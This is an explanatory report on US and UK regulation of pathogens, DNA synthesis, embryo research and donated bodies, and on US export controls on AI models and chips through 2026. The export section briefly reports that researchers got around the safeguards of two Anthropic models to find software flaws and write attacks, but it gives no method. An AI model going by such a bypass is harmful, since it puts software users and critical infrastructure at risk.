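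A facility that holds a Tier 1 agent must also assess each person's suitability before giving them access, and keep assessing it afterwards. It must train staff to report worrying conditions or behaviour in themselves and their colleagues. These assessments and reports can reveal problems that have never reached a court, but they depend heavily on the employer, which may be reluctant to suspend a valued scientist, and on colleagues, who may not want to report a friend. Federal inspectors can check that the facility has a procedure, but they are less able to tell whether people use it honestly.

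### What the rules cost research

Many scientists feared that criminal penalties would drive people away from the field. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes the case of Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and heavy fines, and ended up with a record that threatened his hopes of a military career. Under the transfer rule alone, keeping the samples in the laboratory would not have been an offence.

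Dias and colleagues (2010) looked for wider effects in the published research on anthrax and Ebola. They found that the numbers of papers and authors grew after 2002, and that American organisations collaborated more with each other. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen among those studying a comparison bacterium outside the rules. The largest change was that research on the two agents became roughly two to five times as expensive, measured by papers published per million dollars of US research funding.

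The rules probably account for only part of that increase. Federal spending on defence against biological attack rose steeply after the letters, and new money is often spent on buildings, equipment and training before it leads to papers. The study is more useful as evidence against the fear that research would collapse than as a measure of what compliance cost.

Some collections were lost. In October 2001, Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax cultures, more than 100 vials gathered over about seven decades. The PATRIOT Act had not yet become law, so the university was acting on worries about security rather than the new penalties. Its decision showed how quickly an institution might give up old material once keeping it became a liability. Such cultures can be impossible to replace, and investigators may later want them for comparison.

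Laboratories that kept their agents have recurring compliance work. Staff need a new FBI assessment at least every three years. The facility must inspect itself every year, review its plans, run drills, and keep its records for three years. A large government laboratory can spread this work across many projects. A university with a small collection and only one professor interested in it has more reason to destroy the samples or send them elsewhere. That leaves fewer places to guard, but also fewer people who can do the research.

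### Gene synthesis

The select agent programme works best when a dangerous agent is a physical thing that somebody already holds. Gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a written sequence, lets people obtain genetic material without a sample from another laboratory. CDC partly anticipated this in its 1996 rule, which counted genetic material from a listed agent as a select agent if it could cause disease once placed in a suitable host. But the rule created no routine check on what customers ordered from DNA companies.

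Screening is meant to provide that check by having the supplier compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and verify who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US policy from voluntary guidance in 2010, through industry standards, to an executive order under President Biden that made screening a condition of research funding. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page by the federal health agency ASPR, scientists with federal life-science grants had to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the resulting framework.

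President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025, and in May he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argued that his order had created uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight. In June 2026 Ossoff (2026), a US senator, wrote to the White House science office that after more than 400 days it was still unclear whether a new framework existed.

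The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, explains the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements are phased in and take full effect in October 2027.

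A grant recipient that breaks the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing.

Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, pose the same problem as the veterinary school's freezer, because once a machine is installed, suppliers have no further orders to check. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, and the 2026 policy also covers their use. Under that policy, machines may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work.

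That requirement applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) reports a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that many machines already in laboratories could still be misused. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines. Gronvall also points out that scientists can alter existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects to the 50-nucleotide threshold because someone could divide an order into pieces too short to require screening.

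The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), written before the new policy appeared, argues that American requirements could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. That incentive is weaker while part of the US market remains open to suppliers that do not screen.

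As of December 2026, federal policy requires screening only as a condition of funding. A later president can change the policy without Congress, and NIST's part in it depends on money that Congress may not provide. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, a bill that would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever funds the buyer. It hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

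## Human embryos and donated bodies: rules on obtaining the material

American policy on human embryos, like the DNA screening policy of 2026, works through grants. Since 1996 Congress has refused to pay for research that destroys embryos, but has not banned it. Scientists who obtained embryonic cells with private money could therefore ask the government to fund later research on those cells, and the courts eventually had to decide whether the government could do so. British law on dead bodies also began by regulating supply, and dealt properly with storage and use only after a hospital scandal 170 years later.

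### The embryo rider and the 1999 opinion

The Dickey-Wicker Amendment is a rider, a condition that Congress attaches to a spending bill and must renew each year. It bars the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from funding the creation of human embryos for research, or "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed", discarded or knowingly put at more risk than the law allows for a fetus in the womb. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011) that Congress passed the rider chiefly to stop President Clinton from funding research on embryos left over from fertility treatment.

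In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into nearly any type of cell in the body. To start a "line" of these cells, a scientist removes the inner part of a week-old embryo, which destroys the embryo, and grows the cells in a culture. The cells keep dividing, so laboratories can share copies for years without destroying another embryo. Private sources had paid for Thomson's work, so the rider did not apply to it (NIH 1999). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds most federal medical research, wanted to know whether it could pay other scientists to use the cells.

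HHS's chief lawyer concluded in *Federal Funding for Research Involving Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Rabb, 1999) that this research could receive federal funding. The rider defined an embryo as an "organism", and she reasoned that a stem cell is not an organism because it cannot carry out all the functions of life and would not grow into a human being even in a womb. At a Senate hearing the month before, every expert who answered the question had agreed, including an official of the Catholic bishops' conference.

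This did not answer the main objection, that the research depended on destroying embryos even if the cells themselves were not embryos. In February 1999, members of the U.S. Congress (1999) protested to the Secretary of HHS that NIH was about to fund research that "relies on" that destruction. When NIH drafted funding guidelines, some people commented that nobody could separate deriving the cells from using them. NIH replied by citing Rabb's opinion.

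### A cut-off date, and the limits of a funding condition

NIH had not funded any embryonic stem cell project by the time Clinton left office. President Bush first told the agency to wait, then announced on 9 August 2001 that it could fund research on cell lines that already existed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) said there were more than 60. The embryos used to create the lines had to be surplus from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have given informed consent without financial inducement.

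Bush (2001) described these as lines "where the life and death decision has already been made". His cut-off date answered an objection that Rabb's opinion had left open. A line made by destroying an embryo after 9 August could not qualify for funding, so the grants gave nobody a reason to destroy one. A later White House statement presented the policy as a balance between science and conscience, and the policy does look like a deliberate compromise.

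The fact sheet noted that the policy covered only federal money. A company could still derive new stem cell lines if state law allowed it. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion of state money for stem cell research.

A funding condition of this kind binds only those who accept the money, and usually only for the work it pays for. The main penalty is losing the grant. A general law binds everyone, and breaking it can be a crime. A biologist could derive a new cell line in a privately funded laboratory while also studying an approved line on a federal grant, provided that she kept the two budgets separate. Harrow, the imaginary AI developer, pays for its own training, so a rule attached to research grants would not affect it.

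President Obama lifted the cut-off date in 2009. NIH guidelines issued that July allowed funding for research on lines regardless of when they were derived, if the embryos came from fertility treatment and the donors no longer needed them, consented in writing and received no payment. The ban on funding the derivation of lines remained in place throughout.

| Policy | Federal money to derive a line | Federal money to use a line |
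|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1999–2000 | Barred | Allowed, but NIH made no grants |
| Bush, August 2001 | Barred | Only lines that existed on 9 August 2001 |
| Obama, 2009 | Barred | Lines of any date that met the rules on donation |
| NIH pause, January 2026 | Barred | Lines already approved; no review of new ones |

### What "research" means

James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who worked only with adult stem cells, sued to stop the 2009 policy. The courts let them bring the case because they competed with embryonic stem cell researchers for NIH grants. In August 2010, District Judge Royce Lamberth ordered NIH to stop funding all research on embryonic stem cells. Stanford Law School's *Are We There Yet* (2012) notes that he did so without warning or further argument, and that the appeals court suspended his order the next month. According to Courthouse News, the government claimed the ban would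 close eight projects worth $9.5 million and threaten $64 million already invested in 24 others.

Sherley and Deisher read "research" as an extended process that starts when someone takes the cells from the embryo. The rider refers to an HHS regulation on fetuses, and the rules that go with it define research as a systematic investigation, "including research development, testing and evaluation". On their reading, deriving the cells was the development stage of every later study. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the 2011 ruling, agreed. She pointed out that nothing in the record suggested anyone derived the cells except to study them. She also inferred that Congress wanted the second of the rider's two bans to be broad, because it covers "research" while the first names a specific act, the creation of an embryo.

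The government read "research" to mean a discrete project of the kind a scientist describes in a grant application. The rider covers research "in which" embryos "are" destroyed, and the government distinguished this from research "for which" they "were" destroyed. On this reading, NIH would have to reject an application that included deriving new cells but could approve one that used existing cells from another laboratory.

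The appeals court sided with the government in April 2011, by two votes to one. Under a doctrine called Chevron, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so the majority could accept the government's reading without holding that it was the best one. The majority thought that "research" could mean either a project or a process. The law's use of the present tense favoured NIH, and the plaintiffs' reading would have made a single derivation part of perhaps hundreds of later projects by scientists who had nothing to do with it.

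The majority also noted that Congress had renewed the rider every year without changing it, knowing that NIH had funded this research since 2001. A House report from 2001, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), is more direct evidence. It said that the rider should not limit funding for the lines Bush had approved. Congress could hardly have settled how to treat stem cell lines in 1996, since none existed, although Henderson noted that the report Congress was reacting to had mentioned isolating the cells. From 2001, Congress knew about the separation and chose to leave it in place.

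The court did not decide the difficult case of a scientist who derives a line with private money and then wins a federal grant to study it. The two stages would then look much more like one piece of research. The judges said they did not have to consider this because the plaintiffs had challenged the guidelines as a whole.

In the 2012 appeal, Sherley and Deisher argued that grants increased demand for new lines and so put more embryos at risk. The court answered that the rider does not bar research merely because it creates an incentive to destroy embryos. That is a fair reading of the text, but Bush's cutoff date had removed that incentive, and the 2009 guidelines partly restored it by accepting new lines.

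The plaintiffs lost in 2012, although two of the three judges thought Chevron should never have applied. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in June 2024. The Court said it was not reopening cases already decided under Chevron, so the Sherley result stands. In a new case, though, judges would have to decide for themselves what "research" means. One of the two judges who objected to applying Chevron, Janice Rogers Brown, would have upheld the funding anyway because Congress had accepted it for so long.

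The rider is still in both chambers' spending bills for 2026, according to *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025) by ERLC, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention. In January 2026 NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines while it assessed whether other kinds of cell could replace them (NIH, 2026). Scientists may still use the 503 approved lines, the last of which NIH added in December 2023, so the pause works much like a new cut-off date. ISSCR, the international society for stem cell scientists, urged NIH to keep investing in the field. Also in January, NIH stopped funding research that uses fetal tissue from abortions, but the Associated Press' *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research* reports that scientists could keep using cell lines made from such tissue years ago.

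### Britain's supply of bodies

In early nineteenth-century Britain, the law provided only the bodies of executed murderers for dissection. Medical schools needed far more, and bought them from grave robbers. In 1828 William Burke and William Hare murdered 16 people in Edinburgh and sold the bodies to an anatomist, Robert Knox. Similar murders in London in 1831 led Parliament to act.

The Anatomy Act 1832 created a legal supply of bodies. Anyone in lawful possession of a body, including the master of a workhouse, could pass it to a licensed anatomist unless a relative refused or the dead person had objected, in writing or in front of witnesses during the final illness. Anatomists had to report the bodies they received to government inspectors and arrange a decent burial afterwards.

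The Act undercut the grave robbers, since schools no longer needed to pay them. But it did not require consent, and the poor were the least likely to have a relative who could object and pay for a funeral. The historian Ruth Richardson has shown that nearly all the bodies in London's anatomy schools came from institutions that housed the poor. Parliament understood whose bodies the Act would supply, because opponents said so at the time, and accepted this in return for ending the grave robbers' trade.

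Organs that hospitals removed during post-mortem examinations came under different rules. The Human Tissue Act 1961 let a hospital take parts of a body for treatment, teaching or research if the hospital, after reasonable enquiry, had no reason to believe that the dead person had objected or that a relative did. The Act contained no penalties. It did not limit how long a hospital could keep an organ or require anyone to check what happened to the organ.

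### Alder Hey and the Act of 2004

In September 1999 a witness at a public inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol mentioned a large collection of children's hearts at Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool. The government set up a separate inquiry under Michael Redfern, a barrister, which reported in January 2001. It found that Dick van Velzen, a pathologist who worked at the hospital from 1988 to 1995, had ordered staff to keep every organ from every child who had a post-mortem. Most of the organs stayed in storage. Parents had signed forms that mentioned keeping "tissue", and many did not realise this could mean a whole heart or brain. Some parents held several funerals as the hospital found and returned more organs.

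The 1961 Act did not mention storage, which looks like an oversight. It replaced a law on cornea grafts, and its drafters were thinking largely about transplants, in which surgeons use the tissue almost at once. Parliament had no evident reason to want hospitals to keep organs indefinitely.

The Human Tissue Act 2004 came fully into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in September 2006. It requires an organisation to have consent to remove, store or use material from a dead person for listed purposes, which include research and teaching. If the purpose is dissection, the dead person must have consented in writing, so an institution that holds the body cannot give permission instead. Breaking the consent rules can lead to up to three years in prison. A coroner can order a post-mortem without the family's agreement, but a hospital needs consent to keep the organs for research once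 the coroner has finished with them.

The Human Tissue Authority licenses and inspects places that carry out post-mortems, dissect bodies or store human material for research. A laboratory does not need a licence to store material for a specific project that a recognised ethics committee has approved. The consent rule does not apply to collections that organisations already held when the Act took effect, although storing them for research generally requires a licence. Scientists had warned that an early draft of the Act would make ordinary work on leftover samples a crime. The final Act lets them study anonymous samples from living patients without consent if an ethics committee approves.

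### American gift laws and the brokers

In the United States, every state has adopted some version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law first drafted in 1968. It sets out who may donate a body, how to record the gift, and who may receive it for transplants, treatment, research or education. Like the 1966 law on laboratory animals, it deals mostly with the handover. The 2006 version makes it a crime to buy or sell body parts for transplants or treatment, but not for research or education. It also does not require companies that receive bodies for research to hold a licence or report who buys the parts.

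Reuters investigated the resulting trade in *The Body Trade*, a series that began in October 2017. It calculated that private brokers had received at least 50,000 bodies and distributed more than 182,000 body parts between 2011 and 2015. Many brokers offered free cremation, which appealed to families who could not afford a funeral. One reporter bought a spine and two heads from a Tennessee broker after a few emails. Reuters had also found that an Arizona company supplied bodies for US Army blast tests without the consent of the donors or their families.

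Prosecutors often had to base their cases on the lies people told to obtain the material, as they did with Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria by mail. Megan Hess, who ran a funeral home and a body-broking business from the same building in Colorado, sold bodies and body parts without families' permission. She and her mother pleaded guilty to mail fraud in 2022.

The drafters of 1968 wanted to encourage donations and had hospitals and medical schools in mind, so their silence about brokers was probably an oversight. The same omission in the 2006 revision is harder to explain that way, because a scandal over the sale of donated bodies at the University of California, Los Angeles, had made the trade national news two years earlier.

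Since Reuters' investigation, reform has come mainly from individual states. Arizona passed a licensing law for brokers in 2017. In 2018 Colorado required brokers to register and barred people from owning a substantial share in both a broker and a funeral home. A federal bill, the Consensual Donation and Research Integrity Act, would make brokers register with HHS, accept inspections and track each body. It was first introduced in 2019, and Congress had not passed it by the start of 2025.

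Some American medical schools also continued to take unclaimed bodies. In 2024 NBC News reported that the University of North Texas Health Science Center had received them from two counties and leased some to outside companies, without consent from the dead or their relatives. The centre suspended its body donation programme that September.

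## US export controls on frontier models and computing power, 2025 to 2026

US export law applies to anyone who handles a controlled item, unlike American policy on synthetic DNA and embryo research, which binds people who take federal money. A wilful violation of export law is a crime. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the law for goods and technology with civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. From January 2025, the government tried to extend it to model weights, then to two of Anthropic's models, and then to the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

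### Exports that stay inside one country

US export controls cover exports from the United States and reexports, which send a controlled item from one foreign country to another. They also cover in-country transfers, in which an item gets a new user or a new use within the same foreign country, even if nobody moves it. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for.

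Export controls also apply to sharing technology within the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the regulation on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India, their employer has exported the designs to India and needs a licence if sending them there would require one. The employer needs no licence if the colleague has become an American citizen or permanent resident.

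Deemed-export law covers some transfers inside a company that a rule on sales would miss, because it applies when a foreign employee receives controlled technology. It does not restrict what American staff do with that technology.

### Category 4E091

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a series of rules from those weeks on chips, chip-making equipment and AI. The Diffusion Rule mostly concerned chips. It required a licence to export the most advanced ones to any country, sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of chips that many of them could buy.

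The rule also created category 4E091, the first entry for model weights on the list of controlled items. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a closed model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would have been covered, at about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The category excluded open-weight models of any size. Export law generally does not control information that anyone can obtain, and requiring a licence would achieve little once the file was on the internet. The rule also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. A separate exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries receive controlled items in most of the world without applying for a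 licence.

A companion provision extended the control to weights trained abroad on controlled American chips. Without it, a developer could have avoided the control by training its model in another country.

The "E" in 4E091 is the control list's code for technology, so giving the weights to a foreign employee could count as an export even if the file never left California. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology under the general law too. The rule would have affected engineers who could open or copy the file, not everyone who typed questions into the model. Whether a licence was needed for those engineers depended on their citizenship and the rule's exemptions.

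The category did not cover most internal deployment. Harrow, the imaginary developer, could have trained a model past 10^26 operations and used it in-house for six months without a licence, as long as the weights stayed in the United States and only Americans handled them. It could also have sold online access to a foreign bank, because the bank would have received the model's answers but not its weights.

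BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure which parts were still valid, since some parts restated older guidance. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and deleted 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad. As of December 2026, the control list has no category written for model weights.

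### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after an executive order on voluntary cooperation with AI developers, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published by Mondaq (2026), the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

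The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company by writing to it in confidence. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. This one became public only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it four days later.

According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, another American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The method reportedly let users get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them.

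Anthropic turned both models off for every customer the same day because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and so could not block only foreigners (The Next Web, 2026). American customers therefore lost access too, although the order did not apply to them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed to the press that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

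In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers with foreign staff, as well as developers, to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users. A licence requirement on the supplier could thus lead a law firm or a bank to decide which of its own employees could use a model.

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. The letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention relief for Fable 5.

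| Person | Under the letter of 12 June | After the letter of 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| American on Anthropic's staff | No licence for either model | No change |
| Foreign national on Anthropic's staff | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only |
| Foreign employee of a trusted partner | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only |
| Any other foreign national | Licence for both models | No change |
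| American customer | No licence, but Anthropic had turned both models off | Mythos 5 for approved organisations |

The government withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

### Whether online access is an export

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the shutdown cut off Legion's software developers in Canada. The company called the harm "existential", because competitors would move ahead while it waited. The suit, to which Anthropic was not a party, asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside.

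Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. The Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger usually has to show that the department had no power to act.

The department cited two powers. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might go to a foreign military-intelligence service in a listed country, such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the firm found no precedent for requiring a licence on these grounds for every foreign person, regardless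 of country or purpose. The risk that Chinese intelligence might use Fable 5 does not obviously explain why Legion's programmers in Canada were banned from using it.

To restrict those programmers, the department also had to treat the model as an item that export law covers. Earlier controls had dealt with weights or source code, and Mayer Brown thinks this was the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter didn't name one.

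Even if the model was technology, a deemed export required Anthropic to "release" it. Customers who use Fable 5 online never see its weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated remote use of cloud software as a service and not an export. Those opinions were still on its website when it sent the letter to Anthropic.

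The department might have answered by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If someone can reproduce much of a model from enough of its answers, letting them question it becomes closer to giving them the model.

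Harvard Law Review compares this with the treatment of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can barely read. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from the object code, with difficulty. Deemed-export law still covers source code but not object code, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to make something an export. The distillation argument supports watching for accounts that send millions of systematic queries more than it supports barring a lawyer who asks for help with a contract.

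Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that an answer could itself be technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. For example, a model that gave a user a working design for a controlled weapon component would plainly be releasing technology. But the June letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, and most of the answers it would have prevented did not yet exist.

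Legion also argued that the models and their outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from a separate law on economic sanctions. The Export Control Reform Act has no matching exemption, so the argument would have mattered most if the government had used its sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services to Russia.

No judge ruled on any of these points. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order. Another developer could therefore receive a similar letter and have no ruling to rely on.

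The objection to treating ordinary online use as a release looks strong on the text of the regulations. The department had more orthodox options. Mayer Brown points to a temporary category, 0Y521, in which BIS can list a newly identified technology while it works out a permanent control. With a published entry, every developer would have known which abilities or technical features required a licence. Category 4E091 was also still in the regulations on 12 June, although it covered only model weights and the administration had promised not to enforce it.

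### Control by nationality inside the developer

The order applied to Anthropic's own employees as well as its customers. Few AI rules do this. Whether it applied to an employee depended on nationality. A Canadian engineer on a work visa needed a licence to use Mythos 5 to debug code, test the model for dangerous abilities or improve the safeguards that had worried officials. An American colleague could continue using the model for any purpose, including with its safeguards removed. The restriction would end if the Canadian became a permanent resident, even if the work stayed the same.

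Existing law gave the department a better case against some employees than against customers. Staff who handle weights directly probably receive technology, as Harvard Law Review concludes. Employees who use Mythos 5 through a chat window like the one customers use do not obviously receive more than customers do. The letter treated both groups of employees alike.

The pathogen rules also exclude some people by nationality, but the laboratory's other duties apply no matter who handles the agent. The June letter set no comparable conditions on what Anthropic did with the models. The licence requirement would not have prevented an American employee from connecting Mythos 5 to the company's training systems and losing control of it.

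Nationality is easy to establish from a personnel file and bears some relation to the risk of espionage, but restricting access by nationality does almost nothing to prevent accidents or misuse by insiders. The department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks later, which suggests that it either saw little benefit in restricting them or had not meant to disrupt the company's work so much.

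### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2023 it extended the restriction to chips going elsewhere "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose parent company was headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it seemed that they could rent time on chips that a Malaysian operator had bought.

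An article in the National Law Review (2026) reports that Southeast Asian countries soon rose in the rankings of chip importers, partly because of data centres built to serve Chinese customers and probably also because of smuggling. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power.

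The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to stop this. BIS announced it on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection the next day, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while BIS takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule uses "super intelligence" throughout where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

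A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A company is restricted if it or its parent company is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

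BIS calculates a single chip's total processing performance by taking the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, doubling it because each step is two operations, and multiplying by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre can give restricted companies the use of up to 757 H100s without crossing it.

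The National Law Review made the same calculation for other chips.

| Chip | Approximate score | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

These are small numbers for training a frontier model. At 16-bit precision an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. On those assumptions, 758 H100s would complete about 10^25 operations in a year and would take a decade to reach the old threshold for model weights in category 4E091. The limit is enough for ordinary business use and smaller models. It is less than half of the 26.9 million units, or about 1,700 H100s, that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a licence.

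### How a new customer can create a duty

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Suppose an operator in Finland lawfully bought 3,000 H100s in 2024 and installed them at one site. It rents 400 of them, about 6.3 million units, to a Chinese games company. In March 2027 a Chinese robotics company asks to rent another 400. BIS counts all restricted customers at the site together, so the second lease would bring the total to about 12.7 million units, and the operator would need an American licence before signing it.

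BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer made by the operator, even if no chip has moved and the operator has not bought anything. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty to apply for a licence can fall on anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. A customer's request could therefore require a company that had never dealt with BIS to apply for a licence.

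Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS also counts access by a non-Chinese customer, such as a Finnish firm, that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. If a Shanghai company bought the Finnish firm outright, the firm's existing lease would presumably count too, because the rule goes by the parent company's headquarters. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", so splitting them between two buildings that share work over a network would not lower the operator's total.

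Operators that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". In this respect the rule is stricter than the 2026 policy on benchtop DNA synthesisers, which did not apply to machines already in laboratories.

A second article in the National Law Review (2026) describes how chip sellers must help enforce these rules. A seller must obtain the foreign data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls the customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The seller must also warn the buyer that later changes of use may require a licence.

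One exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. A Chinese shopping or video company may use any number of them for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and it may not generate new content. BIS considers such systems less of a threat. But the same chips can also train a language model, so the exemption relies on the operator knowing what its customer is running.

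The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The limit on serving restricted companies still applies to American operators abroad.

### Security, authority and cost

BIS justifies the rule by arguing that anyone who controls enough computing power can train and run models for military and intelligence work, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. If the government has good reason to keep 10,000 chips out of a Chinese company's data centre, it seems to have good reason to stop the company renting the same number abroad. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Mint that the rule would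 be a big shift even with half-hearted enforcement. Enforcement depends on BIS identifying the customers, often through several layers of companies.

The objection on authority is that the law covers exports, and renting out computing power looks more like a service. BIS once advised that its regulations did not cover providing computational capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign BIS thought it needed new legislation. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers act first.

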